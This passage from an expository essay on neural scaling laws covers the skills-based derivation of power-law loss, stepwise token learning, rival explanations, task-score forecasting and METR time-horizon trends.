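$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

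For large n, an integral approximates the remaining sum:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The average loss is therefore

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a power law above a constant floor, a. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent.

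The table gives an example with α = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 3.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Average loss above the floor | Loss on examples that need skill 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.153 | 0.153 | 3 |
| 400 | 1.077 | 0.077 | 3 |
| 1,600 | 1.038 | 0.038 | 1 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of skills the model has learned halves the average loss above the floor. The loss on examples that need skill 1,000 stays at 3 until the model learns that skill, then drops to 1. Only about one example in 83,000 needs it, so the drop lowers the average loss by 0.00002.

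The small exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, α = 0.076, implies a very large number of rare skills. With an exponent that small, a model that had learned the million most useful skills would still lack the right one for about a third of all examples.

In this model, the aggregate follows a smooth law but is made up of components that change in jumps. This fits how Kaplan and colleagues used "more is different", but it reverses Anderson's case, in which the aggregate acquires the new property.

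Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 versions of a puzzle, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each version, a network had to work out whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each version fairly abruptly, at a scale that differed between versions, and the average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the structure it requires into the data.

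The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They called the latter "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes, and supposed that several skills contribute to each one. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then explain both abrupt and gradual curves.

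How loss changes with the amount of training data is a stricter test of the theory. Suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any skill. With D examples, the last skill it learns is the one for which Dp<sub>n</sub> = τ, so n grows as D<sup>1/(α+1)</sup> and the loss above the floor falls as D<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>. The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. This is evidence against the theory, but it is not decisive because their fits left out the floor.

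### Tokens learned in steps

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, searched for such steps in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation text. A token's loss typically stayed on a high plateau, then fell over a short interval to a lower one. They fitted an S-curve to each token's loss and took the midpoint as the token's learning time. In the examples they show, copies of a model trained with different random seeds learned the same token at about the same time.

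When Wang and colleagues aligned the curves at their midpoints, the falls had similar shapes. The speed at which the average loss falls is then approximately

$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here a is the position on the horizontal axis, which can be training steps, amount of data or model size. The function p(τ) is the distribution of learning times (τ is now a time), and g is the shape shared by the individual falls. Many tokens are learned early, and progressively fewer are learned later, roughly following a power law. By this account, the shape of the loss curve depends mostly on when tokens are learned, rather than on how each one is learned.

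Some of the agreement is automatic, because the average loss is the average of the token losses, so accurate fits to the tokens must also give an accurate fit to the average. It is more informative that one shared shape works nearly as well as a separate shape for each token. The evidence is weaker for model size than for training time, because the models covered only a twelvefold range of compute per token. A token that seems to improve in one step over that range might improve again outside it.

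A training intervention by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence. They used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate learning times, then trained it further with extra weight on passages containing many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch of training. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. Learning times can therefore guide further training as well as summarise a finished run.

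### Rival explanations of the power law

Michaud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trace the power law to an uneven distribution in the text, with a few common patterns and many rare ones. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law without that distribution. They trained small models on random walks across a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links, with each point visited treated as a token. The loss followed a power law with both model size and the amount of data, even though nothing in the data did. An exponential curve fitted the loss much worse.

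Loss can therefore follow a power law even when frequencies don't, although power-law frequencies may still be the cause in language. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on text generated by simpler and simpler language models. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, explain the exponent by redundancy in the data. They start with kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as i<sup>−β</sup>, the error above its floor falls with the number of examples m as

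$$m^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2s}{2s + 1/\beta}$$

where s measures how smooth the target function is. (Their stated assumption has an exponent of −1/β instead of −β, but that doesn't lead to their formula.) With s = 0.5, raising β from 1.5 to 3 raises α from 0.6 to 0.75, so less redundant data make learning faster. They extend the result to language models by assuming that the models' features fall off in a similar way.

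In physics, one law can have several mechanisms behind it. Gases made of very different molecules obey the same gas law, and physicists know why the differences hardly matter. The power law of loss, by contrast, has several proposed explanations, and none is settled. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a "statistical mechanics" underlying the "thermodynamics" they had observed, and admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their formulas. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

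The power law could still be a level-specific law even if the derivation by Michaud and colleagues succeeds. Such a law shouldn't be derivable from the parts in practice, but their derivation starts from skills and how often text requires them, and a skill is already a higher-level concept. If models contain separate skills, these could be the coarse-grained variables that Krakauer and colleagues asked for. Michaud and colleagues used a model's gradients to sort its predictions into apparent skills and found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected power law, but they called this result tentative.

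### Forecasting scores on tasks

Even a perfect law of loss wouldn't necessarily predict test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39%). On those tasks, the scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

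Some of these failures probably come from how researchers set up their tests. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% shows that a researcher can't assume a smooth trend for a new task, but because of these problems with test setup, it isn't a general success rate for forecasts.

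*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The paper reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-curve based on loss. The network also worked on model families not seen in training.

This forecaster passes the test of prediction but isn't a law, because it consists of many fitted parameters rather than a statement about a few higher-level variables. Its success suggests that average loss is too coarse to predict task scores, since the network received token losses that the average hides.

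### Trends over calendar time

Broad measures of ability have followed more regular trends than scores on single tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports one such measure, the "time horizon". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's chance of success is 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

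*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, or eightfold growth per year, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Success on a single task can jump while the horizon rises steadily. If every model completes all tasks up to its horizon and none beyond it, each task goes from failure to success with the release of one model, but the horizon does not itself jump if the tasks cover all lengths evenly.

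The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

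A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with AI companies' own data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Results on tasks that require judgement can also differ from results on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

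Growth has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, puts it at about threefold per year before 2024 and tenfold since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, though the change may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a further acceleration at that company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up in capabilities more broadly, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

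The word "acceleration" needs care when applied to the Epoch index, because an index can rank models correctly even if equal steps on it don't represent equal gains in ability. In that case, whether its trend looks straight or curved depends partly on how its designers spaced the scale.

A straight trend over time would still not be a law, because a release date isn't a property of a model. The date stands in for spending, computer chips, training methods and researchers' effort, and the trend can bend when any of these changes. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate the effect of doubling the training data, but can't use a trend over time to estimate the effect of halving laboratories' budgets. *METR Time Horizons* relied on information outside the trend when it predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, arguing that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding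 successful answers, would by then take up a sizable share of spending on compute.
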